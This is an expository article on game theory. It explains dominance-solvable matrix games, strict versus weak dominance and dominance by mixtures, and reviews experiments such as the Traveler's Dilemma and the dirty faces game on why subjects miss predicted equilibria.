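# Matrix games solved by iterated dominance: why experimental subjects miss the equilibrium, and when the order of moves makes no difference

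## Dominated strategies and how a game is solved by removing them

In a matrix game, one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column, without seeing each other's picks. The cell where the two picks meet gives both payoffs. In some games a player has a dominated strategy, which is a row or column that pays less than another one whatever the opponent does. A player who wants the higher payoff has no reason to choose it, so an analyst can cross it out and then look for dominated strategies in the smaller table that remains. If repeating this leaves a single cell, game theorists call the game dominance-solvable and predict that the players will end up in that cell.

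Experimental subjects often don't choose the predicted strategy. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang ran 200 two-player games on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each game had three rows, three columns and randomly drawn payoffs. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) sorts the row players' choices by how many rounds of deleting dominated strategies it took to find the predicted strategy. Row players chose that strategy at a high rate when one or two rounds were enough, and at a significantly lower rate when it took three or more, although the payoffs still determined the answer. The games also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Looking for the cause requires knowing how to solve a table by hand and what each deletion assumes.

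### Best replies, equilibrium and dominance

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Dominance compares two strategies of the same player. Write p(s, t) for what a player gets from strategy s when the opponent plays t. Strategy s strictly dominates s′ if p(s, t) > p(s′, t) for every t. It weakly dominates s′ if p(s, t) ≥ p(s′, t) for every t and the inequality is strict for at least one t. Weak dominance allows ties, which cause most of the problems described below.

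The best-known example of strict dominance is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here are from *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011), with Row's payoff listed first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2,2 | 0,3 |
| **D** | 3,0 | 1,1 |

If the other player chooses C, a player earns 3 from D and 2 from C. If the other player chooses D, a player earns 1 from D and 0 from C. D strictly dominates C for both players, so one round of elimination solves the game, and the solution (D, D) leaves both worse off than (C, C). An experimenter who sees a subject choose C cannot tell whether the subject missed the dominance or saw it and wanted both players to do well.

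### A game that takes four rounds

In the next table the row player (Row) chooses among T, M and B, and the column player (Column) among L, C and R.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4,1 | 1,2 | 0,0 |
| **M** | 3,2 | 2,3 | 0,1 |
| **B** | 1,4 | 0,2 | 5,1 |

Row has no dominated strategy at the start, since T is the best reply to L, M to C, and B to R. Column can remove R, which gives 0, 1 and 1 against T, M and B, while C gives 2, 3 and 2. Row's only reason to play B was the payoff of 5 against R. Against L and C, B gives Row 1 and 0 while M gives 3 and 2, so Row removes B. Column's reason to keep L was the payoff of 4 against B. Against T and M, L gives Column 1 and 2 while C gives 2 and 3, so Column removes L. Row then removes T, which gives 1 against C, while M gives 2. The remaining cell is (M, C), with payoffs of 2 for Row and 3 for Column. No other cell is better for one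 player without being worse for the other, so the worry about the Prisoner's Dilemma has less force here.

The arithmetic never gets harder than comparing two pairs of numbers. The beliefs do get harder.

| Round | Removed | What the player who drops it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | Column: nothing about Row |
| 2 | B | Row: Column will not play R |
| 3 | L | Column: Row will not play B, because Row trusts Column not to play R |
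| 4 | T | Row: Column will not play L, because Column believes everything in the line above |

Crawford's lecture notes *Behavioral Game Theory* (2008) work through another three-by-three game with the same four deletions in the same order and give the general rule that the number of levels of "I know that you know" equals the number of rounds. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, state the same correspondence for players who can reason through only a limited number of levels. In a two-player game, k rounds of strict elimination leave exactly the strategies that k levels of such reasoning can justify.

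Row's problem is harder than Column's, because Row needs four rounds of elimination to reach M, while Column needs three to reach C. Departing from (M, C) is not always a mistake. A Row player who thinks Column may well play R carelessly has good reason to choose B for the 5. How likely that carelessness must be to justify B depends on the size of the payoffs.

A round is one pass over the whole table, in which both players delete all their dominated strategies. In the game above, each round removes a single strategy, but Apt gives a three-by-three example in which both players can delete a strategy in the same round, so four deletions take only three rounds. Experimenters will report different numbers for that game depending on whether they count deletions or rounds.

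### When only a mixture dominates

Sometimes no single strategy is better than the one under suspicion, but a random combination of others is. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, give an example, shown here with a top payoff of 4 instead of their 3:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4,0 | 0,1 |
| **M** | 0,0 | 4,1 |
| **B** | 1,1 | 1,0 |

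Playing T and M with equal probability strictly dominates B, because it gives an expected payoff of 2 whichever column is played, while B gives 1. Neither T nor M dominates B alone, since B beats T when Column plays R and beats M when Column plays L. Once B is removed, R strictly dominates L. Once L is removed, M strictly dominates T, which leaves (M, R).

Removing B in the first step does not require assuming that people randomize. In a finite two-player game, some strategy or mixture strictly dominates B if and only if B is not a best reply to any belief about the opponent. Here, whatever odds Row puts on L and R, at least one of T and M does better than B. A subject who compares the rows two at a time will not find this, and Alon and colleagues interpret the experimental evidence as showing that people have far more difficulty with dominance by a mixture than with dominance by a single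 strategy. They leave mixtures out of their main definition of solvability.

### Why strict elimination is safe

Strict elimination never removes a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium each strategy is a best reply to the other, and a strictly dominated strategy is not a best reply to anything, so the first round can't remove either equilibrium strategy. Both are still in the table afterwards, so the same argument applies to every later round. Apt also states the converse for finite games, that an equilibrium of the reduced table is an equilibrium of the original one. So if strict elimination leaves one cell, that cell is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even counting equilibria in which players randomise.

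The order of deletion makes no difference to the result. Suppose an analyst overlooks a dominated strategy and deletes others first. The strategy that dominates it still gives a higher payoff against every opposing strategy that remains. If the dominating strategy has itself been deleted, whatever dominated it gives an even higher payoff and takes its place. The overlooked strategy therefore stays dominated until it is deleted, so every order of deletion ends in the same table.

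This result requires a finite game. In Apt's counterexample, each player names a natural number and receives that number as payoff. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one. Depending on which numbers the analyst removes at each step, elimination can leave no strategies, leave one per player, or never end. This problem doesn't arise in experiments that use printed payoff tables, because those games are finite.

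### What goes wrong with ties

In the next game Row chooses L or R, and Column chooses l or r. If Row plays L, both get 4 whatever Column does.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4,4 | 4,4 |
| **R** | 0,1 | 6,3 |

Column gets 4 from either strategy if Row plays L. If Row plays R, Column gets 1 from l and 3 from r, so r weakly dominates l. Once l is removed, Row gets 4 from L and 6 from R, so L is removed too, and the solution is (R, r).

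But (L, l) is also a Nash equilibrium. Against l, switching to R would cut Row's payoff from 4 to 0. Against L, Column gets 4 either way. Column prefers this equilibrium, since (R, r) would give Column only 3. The equilibrium depends on Row's fear of l, a choice that would lower Column's payoff by 2 points if Row played R. Game theorists call this an incredible threat. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, found that subjects were much more likely to use and to fear such threats when they saw a problem as a single-stage game than when they saw it in several stages.

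The case against playing l is weaker than the case against a strictly dominated strategy, because it depends on what Column believes. A Column player who is certain of L loses nothing by choosing l. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) explain in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* that ruling out l requires a player, before deliberating, to give every strategy of the other player some positive probability, however small. This requirement is hard to reconcile with repeated elimination, in which the players begin by treating no strategy as impossible and then treat each deleted strategy as impossible.

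Weak elimination can also delete every equilibrium in which the players do not randomise. Apt starts with Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. He adds a third strategy, Edge, and if either player chooses it, both lose 1. (Edge, Edge) is an equilibrium because neither player can avoid the loss by switching alone, and it is the only equilibrium without randomising. But Edge is weakly dominated, so weak elimination removes it and leaves ordinary Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Weak elimination does not create new equilibria, however, so if it ends in a single cell, that cell is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

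The order of deletion now matters too, as a table from Osborne and Rubinstein makes plain. (Row's payoffs of 1 and 2 in their version are 2 and 3 here, which changes nothing in the argument.)

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2,1 | 0,0 |
| **M** | 2,1 | 3,1 |
| **B** | 0,0 | 3,1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If only T is deleted, R weakly dominates L for Column, so Column plays R and the payoffs are 3 and 1. If only B is deleted, L weakly dominates R, so Column plays L and the payoffs are 2 and 1. The earlier argument for strict dominance does not apply here because M is better than T only when Column plays R. Once R is deleted, M and T tie, and there is no longer a reason to delete T.

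The usual remedy, which Bicchieri and Schulte defend, is to delete all weakly dominated strategies of all players in every round. This gives a single result, but sometimes an uninformative one. In the table above, it removes T and B together. Column then gets 1 from either L or R, so the procedure stops without predicting Column's choice. Apt gives a two-by-three game that can be solved by deleting only some of the dominated strategies in a round, but not by deleting all of them. Anyone who reports that a game is solvable by weak dominance should therefore say which order of deletion solves it.

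### One equilibrium is not the same as one survivor

If strict elimination leaves a single cell, that cell is the game's unique equilibrium. But a game can have a unique equilibrium that elimination does not reach. The economist Eric Rasmusen gives an example in a short note, *Example Where Iterated Dominance Does Not Lead to the Unique Nash Equilibrium* (2001).

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
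| **Up** | 50,1 | 1,35 | 1,1 |
| **Middle** | 1,35 | 50,1 | 1,1 |
| **Down** | 1,1 | 1,1 | 10,10 |

(Down, Right) is the only cell from which neither player wants to move. But elimination cannot begin, because no strategy is dominated. Up is Row's best reply to Left, Middle to Center and Down to Right, and each of Column's strategies is also the best reply to one of Row's.

The game has two more equilibria in which the players randomise, as Rasmusen suspected but did not check. In one, Row tosses a coin between Up and Middle, and Column tosses one between Left and Center. Row's expected payoff is then 25.5 and Column's is 18, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Both payoffs are higher than the 10 that each player gets at (Down, Right), so a subject who avoids Down is not obviously making a mistake. In the other mixed equilibrium, each player randomises over all three strategies.

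A game in Crawford's notes makes the point without that complication, because its equilibrium is unique even when players may randomise.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 7,0 | 0,5 | 0,7 |
| **M** | 5,0 | 2,2 | 5,0 |
| **B** | 0,7 | 0,5 | 7,0 |

The equilibrium is (M, C), and again no strategy is dominated, even by a mixture. Row would play T if expecting L, Column would play L if expecting B, Row would play B if expecting R, and Column would play R if expecting T. This chain can repeat indefinitely, and every player in it is rational and believes the others are rational. To reach (M, C), we must also assume that the two players hold the same beliefs about how the game will go, which does not follow from their rationality and their belief in each other's rationality.

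An experimenter should therefore interpret the same choice differently in the two kinds of game. A Row player who picks T in the four-round game either missed a step or doubted that Column would take all the earlier ones. In Crawford's game, the same choice is consistent with unlimited reasoning by both players and a wrong guess about the other. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, made this argument with a similar table, whose unique equilibrium gives each player 3. Players who stay in the four corner cells and outguess each other equally often average 3.5.

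Larger games are also less likely to be solvable. Alon and colleagues calculated the exact probability that a random game, in which one player has two strategies and the other has n, can be solved by repeatedly removing strategies that are strictly dominated by another single strategy. The probability is three-quarters for n = 2, five-eighths for n = 3 and about 35 per cent for n = 10, and it falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Among solvable games, the number of rounds needed rises quickly with the number of strategies.

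## How to measure the strength of dominance, and whether it changes play

In the four-round game, Row gets 2 more from M than from B if Column plays L or C, and 5 less if Column plays R. Row therefore does better with M only if the probability that Column avoids R is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. C gives Column 2 more than R against T or M, and 1 more against B. If Row's payoff of 5 were raised to 20, Row would have to be 91 per cent sure that Column would avoid R, but Column's gain from choosing C over R would not change.

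Either quantity can be called the strength of dominance. Authors also call dominance "strong" or "weak" depending on whether the table contains ties, and sometimes depending on whether a single strategy or only a mixture dominates. An experimenter can often change one of these while holding the others fixed, so each needs its own formula.

### Ties, margins, thresholds and mixtures

Let s be the better strategy and s′ the worse one, and let d(t) = p(s, t) − p(s′, t) be the payoff margin between them when the opponent plays t. Dominance is strict if the smallest d(t) is positive, and weak if the smallest is zero and some other d(t) is positive. The distinction does not depend on how large the positive margins are, so a strategy that pays one cent more in every column dominates strictly, while one that pays $100 more in nine columns and ties in the tenth dominates only weakly.

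The size of the margin depends on how the player expects the opponent to play. If the player gives each opposing strategy t the probability q(t), the expected margin is D = Σ q(t)d(t). Experimenters who have not measured beliefs often weight all columns equally, which assumes that the player considers each opposing strategy equally likely.

The threshold probability applies to the other player, who must decide whether to rely on the opponent not playing s′. Suppose that relying on this gains g if the opponent avoids s′ and loses l if the opponent plays it. Relying on it gives a higher expected payoff when the probability of avoidance is above l/(g + l). In the four-round game, g is 2 and l is 5. Beard and Beil varied this threshold between 57 and 96 per cent by changing a few payoffs, according to calculations in Wang's (2025) lecture slides, *Dominance-Solvable Games*.

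For dominance by a mixture, let w(s) be the weight that the mixture puts on each of the other strategies. The strength is the largest margin that some choice of weights can guarantee:

v = max over w of min over t of [Σ w(s)p(s, t) − p(s′, t)]

If v is positive, some mixture strictly dominates s′. By the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games, v is also the smallest expected loss from playing s′ across all beliefs about the opponent. In the earlier game where T and M together dominate B, someone who expects L and R equally often gets an average of 2 from T, 2 from M and 1 from B. They lose 1 by choosing B, and any other belief makes the loss larger.

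The table applies these measures to three games from the previous section.

| Game | Dominated strategy | Margins, case by case | Smallest | Average | Other player's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-round game | R, by C | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 71% |
| Game where L gives both players 4 | l, by r | 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Game where only a mixture dominates | B, by T and M equally | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

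The averages in the last two rows are equal. But a Column player who is certain of L loses nothing by playing l, whereas playing B lowers Row's payoff by at least 1 under every belief.

### What a tie does to a player who makes mistakes

Subjects do not always take the better strategy, so predicting their choices requires a rule that turns payoff differences into frequencies. The most common one is the logit rule. For a choice between s and s′, the odds of the better strategy are

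P(s)/P(s′) = exp(λD)

where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes ever closer to always giving a best reply. Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, uses the rule in this form for games with any number of strategies.

In the game where L gives both players 4, r gives Column 2 more than l if Row plays R and the same if Row plays L. A Column player who gives R the probability q therefore expects 2q more from r than from l, and under the logit rule the odds of choosing r are exp(2λq). With λ = 1, that player chooses r 88 per cent of the time when q is 1, 73 per cent when q is 0.5, and 55 per cent when q is 0.1. When q is zero, the player chooses r half the time, and would do so even if r's advantage over l were 200 instead of 2, because the rule multiplies that advantage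 by the probability that Row plays R.

Under strict dominance, the odds of choosing the better strategy are at least exp(λm), where m is the smallest margin. This minimum may be very low. With λ = 1 again, a strict margin of 0.1 in every column leads players to choose the better strategy only 52 per cent of the time. A player can therefore have a much better reason to avoid a weakly dominated strategy with a large margin in a likely case than to avoid a strictly dominated one that costs a few cents.

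Schotter and colleagues ran this game. According to Wang's tabulation, 43 per cent of Row players chose R and 20 per cent of Column players chose the weakly dominated l. In another version Column moved after seeing Row's choice, so a Column player who had to move knew that choosing l would mean 2 fewer points. Only 2 per cent chose it. If the Column players in the first version expected R about as often as Row players chose it, their behaviour implies a λ of about 1.6, and the logit rule then predicts that 4 per cent will choose l once R is certain. That is close to the observed 2 per cent, but one fitted number and one prediction make a weak test, and the two versions differed in more than the tie.

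### The Traveler's Dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu published the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. Two travellers have lost identical objects, and the airline asks each to name the value without consulting the other. It pays each traveller the lower of the two claims, then adds a reward for the one who claimed less and deducts an equal penalty from the one who claimed more. If the claims are equal, each gets that amount.

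In this example, the possible claims are 2, 3 and 4, and the reward and penalty are both 2. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| Own claim | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Claim 3 gives more than claim 4 against 3 and against 4, but both give 0 against 2, so 3 only weakly dominates 4. Claim 2 also only weakly dominates 4, because both give 4 against 4. Claiming 2 or 3 with equal probability removes the ties, giving 1, 3.5 and 4.5 against claims 2, 3 and 4, while claim 4 gives 0, 1 and 4. The mixture with the largest guaranteed margin over claim 4 puts one-third on claim 2 and two-thirds on claim 3, and it beats claim 4 by at least two-thirds of a point whatever the other player does. Once both players drop 4, claim 2 strictly dominates claim 3, giving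 2 rather than 0 against claim 2 and 4 rather than 3 against claim 3, so the solution is that both claim 2.

This game appears to need weak dominance if strategies are compared one pair at a time, but strict dominance solves it once mixtures are allowed. The same holds for larger versions. Suppose that claims run in whole cents from 180 to 300 and the penalty is 5 cents. Claiming 299 beats claiming 300 by 5 cents if the other player claims 299 and by 4 cents if they claim 300. The two claims tie in the other 119 columns. Yet 300 is not a best reply to any belief, so some mixture strictly dominates it. If the highest claim the player thinks the other might make is below 300, matching it does better than claiming 300, because it avoids the penalty against that claim and ties against all lower ones. If the highest is 300, claiming 299 does better.

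Once 300 is removed, 299 is the top claim and is then removed for the same reason. Every claim below the top one is the best reply to the claim one cent higher, so each round removes only one claim, and reaching 180 takes 120 rounds.

### Changing the penalty and leaving the equilibrium alone

The equilibrium is the lowest claim whatever the penalty, provided that the penalty exceeds one cent. The number of rounds does not depend on the penalty either. What changes is the cost of being undercut. Consider a player who is deciding between the lowest claim and one cent below the highest, and who thinks that the other player will make either the lowest or the highest claim. The ambitious claim pays if the probability of the highest claim is above

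R / (R + max − min − 1)

where R is the penalty and max and min are the highest and lowest claims. With claims from 180 to 300, that probability is 4 per cent for a penalty of 5 cents and 60 per cent for a penalty of 180.

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, had students make claims between 80 and 200 cents over ten rounds, each with a newly drawn partner. Each group played with one of six penalties. The last column of the table applies the formula above to this claim range.

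| Penalty (cents) | Average claim, last five rounds | Probability of a high claim needed to justify one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 4% |
| 10 | 186 | 8% |
| 20 | 119 | 14% |
| 25 | 138 | 17% |
| 50 | 85 | 30% |
| 80 | 81 | 40% |

At the two highest penalties the students were almost at the equilibrium of 80, and at the two lowest they were close to the other end of the range. The averages for 20 and 25 cents are in the wrong order, but with only one group at each penalty, one or two stubborn subjects can change an average a lot. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a page of instructions for classroom experiments at the University of Virginia, uses this contrast as its default set-up.

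Repetition could have produced the gap, since subjects learn from what their partners do. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) therefore had subjects play each version only once. Fifty subjects chose claims between 180 and 300 cents, first with one penalty and then, after other games, with the other; the penalties were 180 and 5. With the high penalty, close to 80 per cent claimed 180, and the average was 201. With the low penalty, about the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280.

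A theory in which people miss the equilibrium because they stop after too few steps of reasoning cannot explain this by itself. The same people played both games, and both games take 120 rounds of elimination, yet most of them chose the prediction in one and the opposite extreme in the other. Subjects also didn't have to work through 120 rounds to claim 180. With a penalty of 180, claiming 180 pays 180 if the other player does the same and 360 if the other player claims more, while a higher claim pays nothing against 180. A cautious person would choose 180 after a quick look at the payoffs, so the high rate of equilibrium play is poor evidence that subjects reasoned their way to the equilibrium.

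The high penalty also changes the kind of dominance, which makes the comparison less clean. When the penalty is 180, a claim of 180 earns at least 60 cents more than a claim of 300 whatever the other player claims, so a single strategy strictly dominates the top claim, whereas only a mixture does when the penalty is 5. Goeree and Holt's two versions therefore differ in the margin, in the threshold and in how easy the dominance is to see.

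Subjects with a low penalty may also have had good reasons to claim a lot. If both claim 300, each earns $3.00, only 4 cents less than a claim of 299 would have brought. Someone who expects most others to claim 300, or who would like both players to do well, therefore gives up very little by claiming 300 too. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* describes a design that helps to separate these influences by giving each player their own reward and penalty, so the experimenters could raise one player's without raising the other's. Raising a subject's own penalty accounted for the whole fall in claims that came from raising both. Raising the other player's penalty lowered claims significantly when the subject's own penalty was low.

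This result fits the logit rule fairly well. A subject's own penalty directly changes their own payoff margins. The other player's penalty affects the subject's choice only if they predict how that player will respond to it, which takes an additional step of reasoning. Subjects who had little at stake themselves seem to have taken that step to some extent.

High claims are also hard to interpret because they can come from different starting points. A subject may start at the upper limit of 300 and undercut by a few cents, or imagine a random claim and reply to that. To address this, the second chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), written with David Freeman, varies the upper and lower limits of the range as well as the penalty. Each subject played many versions without learning the results, and subjects differed widely in how far they reasoned. The method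 is useful to a designer because moving the upper limit also moves the claims of subjects who start there, without changing the margins from undercutting.

### Dirty faces, with ties and without

Penalty experiments change the margin by which one strategy dominates another. To isolate the effect of payoff ties, an experimenter needs a game in which a small change turns weak dominance into strict dominance and does little else. The dirty faces game comes close. It derives from a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, about three ladies laughing in a railway carriage, all with dirty faces. One of them infers from the others' continued laughter that her own face must be dirty.

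Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, turned the puzzle into an experiment. In the two-player version, each player is type X (dirty) with probability 0.8 and otherwise type O (clean), and sees only the other's type. If at least one player is an X, the experimenter announces it. Each player then chooses Up, which pays nothing, or Down, which pays an X $1 and costs an O $5. If both choose Up, they see this and choose once more. If either chooses Down, the game ends.

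A player who sees an O knows at once that they are the X and should choose Down. A player who sees an X has learned nothing from the announcement, and Down has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 dollars, so they should choose Up and wait. If the partner also chose Up, the partner must have seen an X too, so the waiting player can conclude that they are an X and choose Down in the second round. This inference takes two steps because it relies on the partner having taken the first.

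The dirty faces game has an advantage over the Traveler's Dilemma, in which both players earn less when they follow the theory. In dirty faces, everyone does better when everyone reasons correctly, so players have no reason to depart from the solution out of kindness.

In Wang's counts for the two-player game, seven of the eight subjects who saw an O chose Down immediately. Among pairs with two Xs that reached the second round, 15 of 28 choices were Down. That is close to what coin tosses would produce, even though many of the subjects were students at the California Institute of Technology, who are unusually good at such puzzles. The sample is small, however.

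Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, objected that these numbers do not measure reasoning properly because Weber's payoffs contain a tie. A player who sees an O can get $1 either by choosing Down now or by choosing Up now and Down in the next round. Waiting loses money only if the partner ends the game first, and a partner who sees an X has no reason to do so. Immediate Down therefore only weakly dominates waiting. If some players wait, choosing Up in the first round no longer proves that a player saw an X, and the partner may reasonably choose Up again in the second.

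Chan finds four equilibria in pure strategies in the two-player game and infinitely many when players can randomise. The order of deletion matters here as well. If the analyst first deletes waiting by the player who sees an O, the rest of the argument still works. If the analyst first deletes the strictly dominated move of Down in the first round by the player who sees an X, no remaining strategy makes waiting worse than immediate Down. The two tie, and the deletion stops.

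This is a fair criticism of the theory, but the payoffs limit how far it can justify subjects' choices. Let σ be the probability that a partner who knows they are an X waits anyway. Chan shows that Down in the second round is still the better choice if σ ≤ pα/((1 − p)β), where p is the chance of being an X, α the reward and β the loss. With Weber's payoffs the right-hand side is 0.8. A subject who chose Up twice because of the tie would have had to believe that more than 80 per cent of informed partners would wait for no reason, when in fact one in eight did.

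Chan removed the tie by shrinking every payoff by a fifth for each round that passes, so a correct Down is worth 100 points in the first round and 80 in the second. Choosing Down immediately now strictly dominates waiting, and the game has a single equilibrium. In October 2004, 90 students at the University of Adelaide played fourteen times each with the same partners, 42 of them in pairs and 48 in groups of three. The chance of an X was two-thirds, and a false claim lost 400 points. The table gives the share of subjects whose actions agreed with the theory.

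| Steps of reasoning needed | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sees no X) | 94% | 92% |
| 2 (sees one X) | 62% | 52% |
| 3 (sees two Xs) | not possible | 55% |

Chan compares pairs in which both subjects were Xs with the same pairs in Weber's experiment. In the new data 56 per cent of these subjects followed the theory, against 53 per cent in Weber's, and Chan concludes that removing the extra equilibria seems to have had no influence. But the 56 per cent covers all 268 subjects in those pairs, including those whose partner ended the game too early. Lin analysed the same data decision by decision and found that subjects who saw an X reached the second round 170 times and chose Down in 62 per cent of those cases, somewhat better than the 15 of 28 (54 per cent) in Weber's data. The Adelaide students also came from a less selective university, as Chan notes, so the strict payoffs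 may have helped by more than the raw difference.

The waiting cost had a small effect partly because the tie in Weber's game was not exact in practice, and players who saw an O already had a reason not to wait. In the first round of pairs with two Xs, 4 of 36 choices were Down, although the player could not know their type. If partners end the game by mistake about one time in nine, a player who sees an O and waits gives up about 11 cents in expectation. Under the logit rule, this loss would make such a player more likely to act without waiting, and seven of eight did so.

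It did less for the subjects who had to take the second step. For Chan's payoffs the limit on σ is one-half, and only about 6 per cent of subjects who saw an O failed to choose Down at once. Trusting one's partner was therefore very profitable, and the 38 per cent who chose Up in the second round were either unable to draw the inference or far too pessimistic about their partners. By Lin's count, subjects who saw an X chose Down in the first round 21 per cent of the time. That choice has an expected payoff of −67 points whatever the partner does, so no belief about partners can justify it.

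Bayer and Chan (2009), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, directly compared Weber's payoffs with the strict version. In groups of three, the strict version increased agreement with the equilibrium in situations that require common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone reasons correctly, knows that the others do, and so on. In pairs it made no difference. They conclude that a considerable part of the failure to reach equilibrium comes from doubts about other players. Chan's own data support this. Among subjects who needed two steps, those in pairs did significantly better than those in threes (p = 0.006), where there are more partners who might make a mistake.

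Doubt about partners' rationality does not fully explain the failures. Lin reports that subjects still failed in two later studies that replaced the partners with computer players programmed to be fully rational. In Lin's own experiment, 118 students at the University of California, Irvine, each played twelve dirty faces games of up to five rounds, all with strict payoffs. Lin varied the reward for a correct claim and the share of the payoff that remained after each round of waiting, which was 60, 80 or 95 per cent.

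Over 80 per cent of subjects who saw a clean face claimed immediately. Of those who saw a dirty face and reached the second round, 60 per cent claimed, about the same share as Weber and Chan had found. At every waiting cost, the share of such claims rose or stayed level as the reward increased, but the differences between payoff versions were only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

Half of the students, instead of playing round by round, committed at the start to a plan such as "wait twice, then claim", which the computer carried out. In theory this is the same game. But only 22 per cent of the plans that reached the second round included a claim there, and 37 per cent of the students who saw a dirty face planned to wait for ever, against 14 per cent in the round-by-round version. Dominance was strict in both versions. The way the game was presented therefore mattered more than the tie ever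 had in two-player games, and a payoff table presents a game in the less helpful way, as a plan chosen in advance.

### A dominant strategy that needs no trust

In dirty faces, a subject may fail the second step because they doubt their partner. Such doubts don't matter in the two-person guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average of the two numbers wins a fixed prize, or half of it in a tie. The lower number always wins, because if the numbers are a and b with a < b, two-thirds of their average is (a + b)/3, which is closer to a. Zero therefore beats every positive number and ties with zero. It weakly dominates every other choice, so a player who wants the prize can choose it whatever they expect the opponent to do.

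With more players this is not true, because two-thirds of the average can be well above zero if others choose high numbers. A player who knows the equilibrium may therefore sensibly avoid it. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, used the two-person game to find out whether subjects who miss zero doubt the other players or have not understood the problem. Their subjects were first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory. Of the 132 who played the two-person game first, 13 chose zero and 28 chose numbers above 50. Grosskopf and Nagel had earlier found that economists at conferences also chose numbers well above zero.

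Ties explain part of this. A subject who expects the other player to say 50 wins with 33 just as surely as with 0. Zero does better than 33 only if the other player might go below 33. If the other player chooses at random between 0 and 100, picking 33 loses about a third of the time, which costs around 20 cents on average when the prize is 64 cents. A student who reasons as in the larger game, with "they'll say 50, so I'll say 33", never considers a case in which zero looks better. But ties do not explain why a fifth of the subjects went above 50, since such numbers lose to most opponents one might imagine.

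The experiment then varied what subjects learned during ten rounds against the same partner. The table shows the share who chose zero in the last round.

| What subjects learned after each round | Chose zero in round 10 |
|---|---|
| The partner's number, the target and their own payoff | 25 of 34 (74%) |
| Only whether they had won | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Nothing | 13 of 52 (25%) |

Subjects who saw their partner's number learned to choose lower numbers. Those who knew only that they had lost did no better by the end than those who got no feedback. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that subjects reached zero by adapting to what they saw and hardly at all by working out the dominance. Two other observations support this conclusion. Among winners who had chosen zero, 6 of 56 in the best-informed group and 14 of 93 in the uninformed group chose a higher number in the next round. Subjects who had first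 played the large-group version also chose higher numbers when they moved to the two-person version. A player who understood that the lower number always wins would not do either.

In *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, Chou, McConnell and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to the instructions and procedures rather than to a basic inability to think strategically. They argue that many subjects never understood the game form, meaning the link between the numbers that the two players choose and who gets the prize. If so, we cannot tell from a choice of 40 whether the subject obeys dominance, because the subject was not playing the game that the experimenter analysed.

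This explanation accounts for Grosskopf and Nagel's feedback result about as well as their own does. Subjects who see a partner win with a lower number, round after round, learn that the lower number wins, which the instructions leave them to work out. The difference between the explanations matters for experimental design, because neither strict payoffs nor larger margins will help subjects who have misread the game. An experimenter can easily check for misreading by asking subjects before play who wins if one player says 20 and the other says 60. Those who answer incorrectly have misunderstood the instructions, while those who answer correctly and still choose 40 have trouble with dominance.

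### Ruling nothing out and ruling something out

These experiments concern people who make errors. Weak dominance also causes problems for players who make none, because treating every strategy as possible conflicts with deleting strategies round by round, as the following game shows.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1,1 | 1,0 |
| **B** | 1,0 | 0,1 |

T weakly dominates B, with a tie if Column plays L. If Row avoids B, Column gets 1 from L and 0 from R, so Column plays L. If both players know this, Row is certain that Column will play L. T and B give Row the same payoff against L, so Row no longer has a reason to avoid B. But if Row might play B, Column might play R, which gives Row a reason to avoid B again. So no pair of strategy sets exists in which each player avoids exactly the strategies that are weakly dominated given the other's set.

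Samuelson (1992), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies differs from repeatedly deleting those strategies, and that in some games such common knowledge cannot exist. Strict dominance has no such problem, because a strictly dominated strategy remains a bad choice whichever of the opponents' strategies the player rules out.

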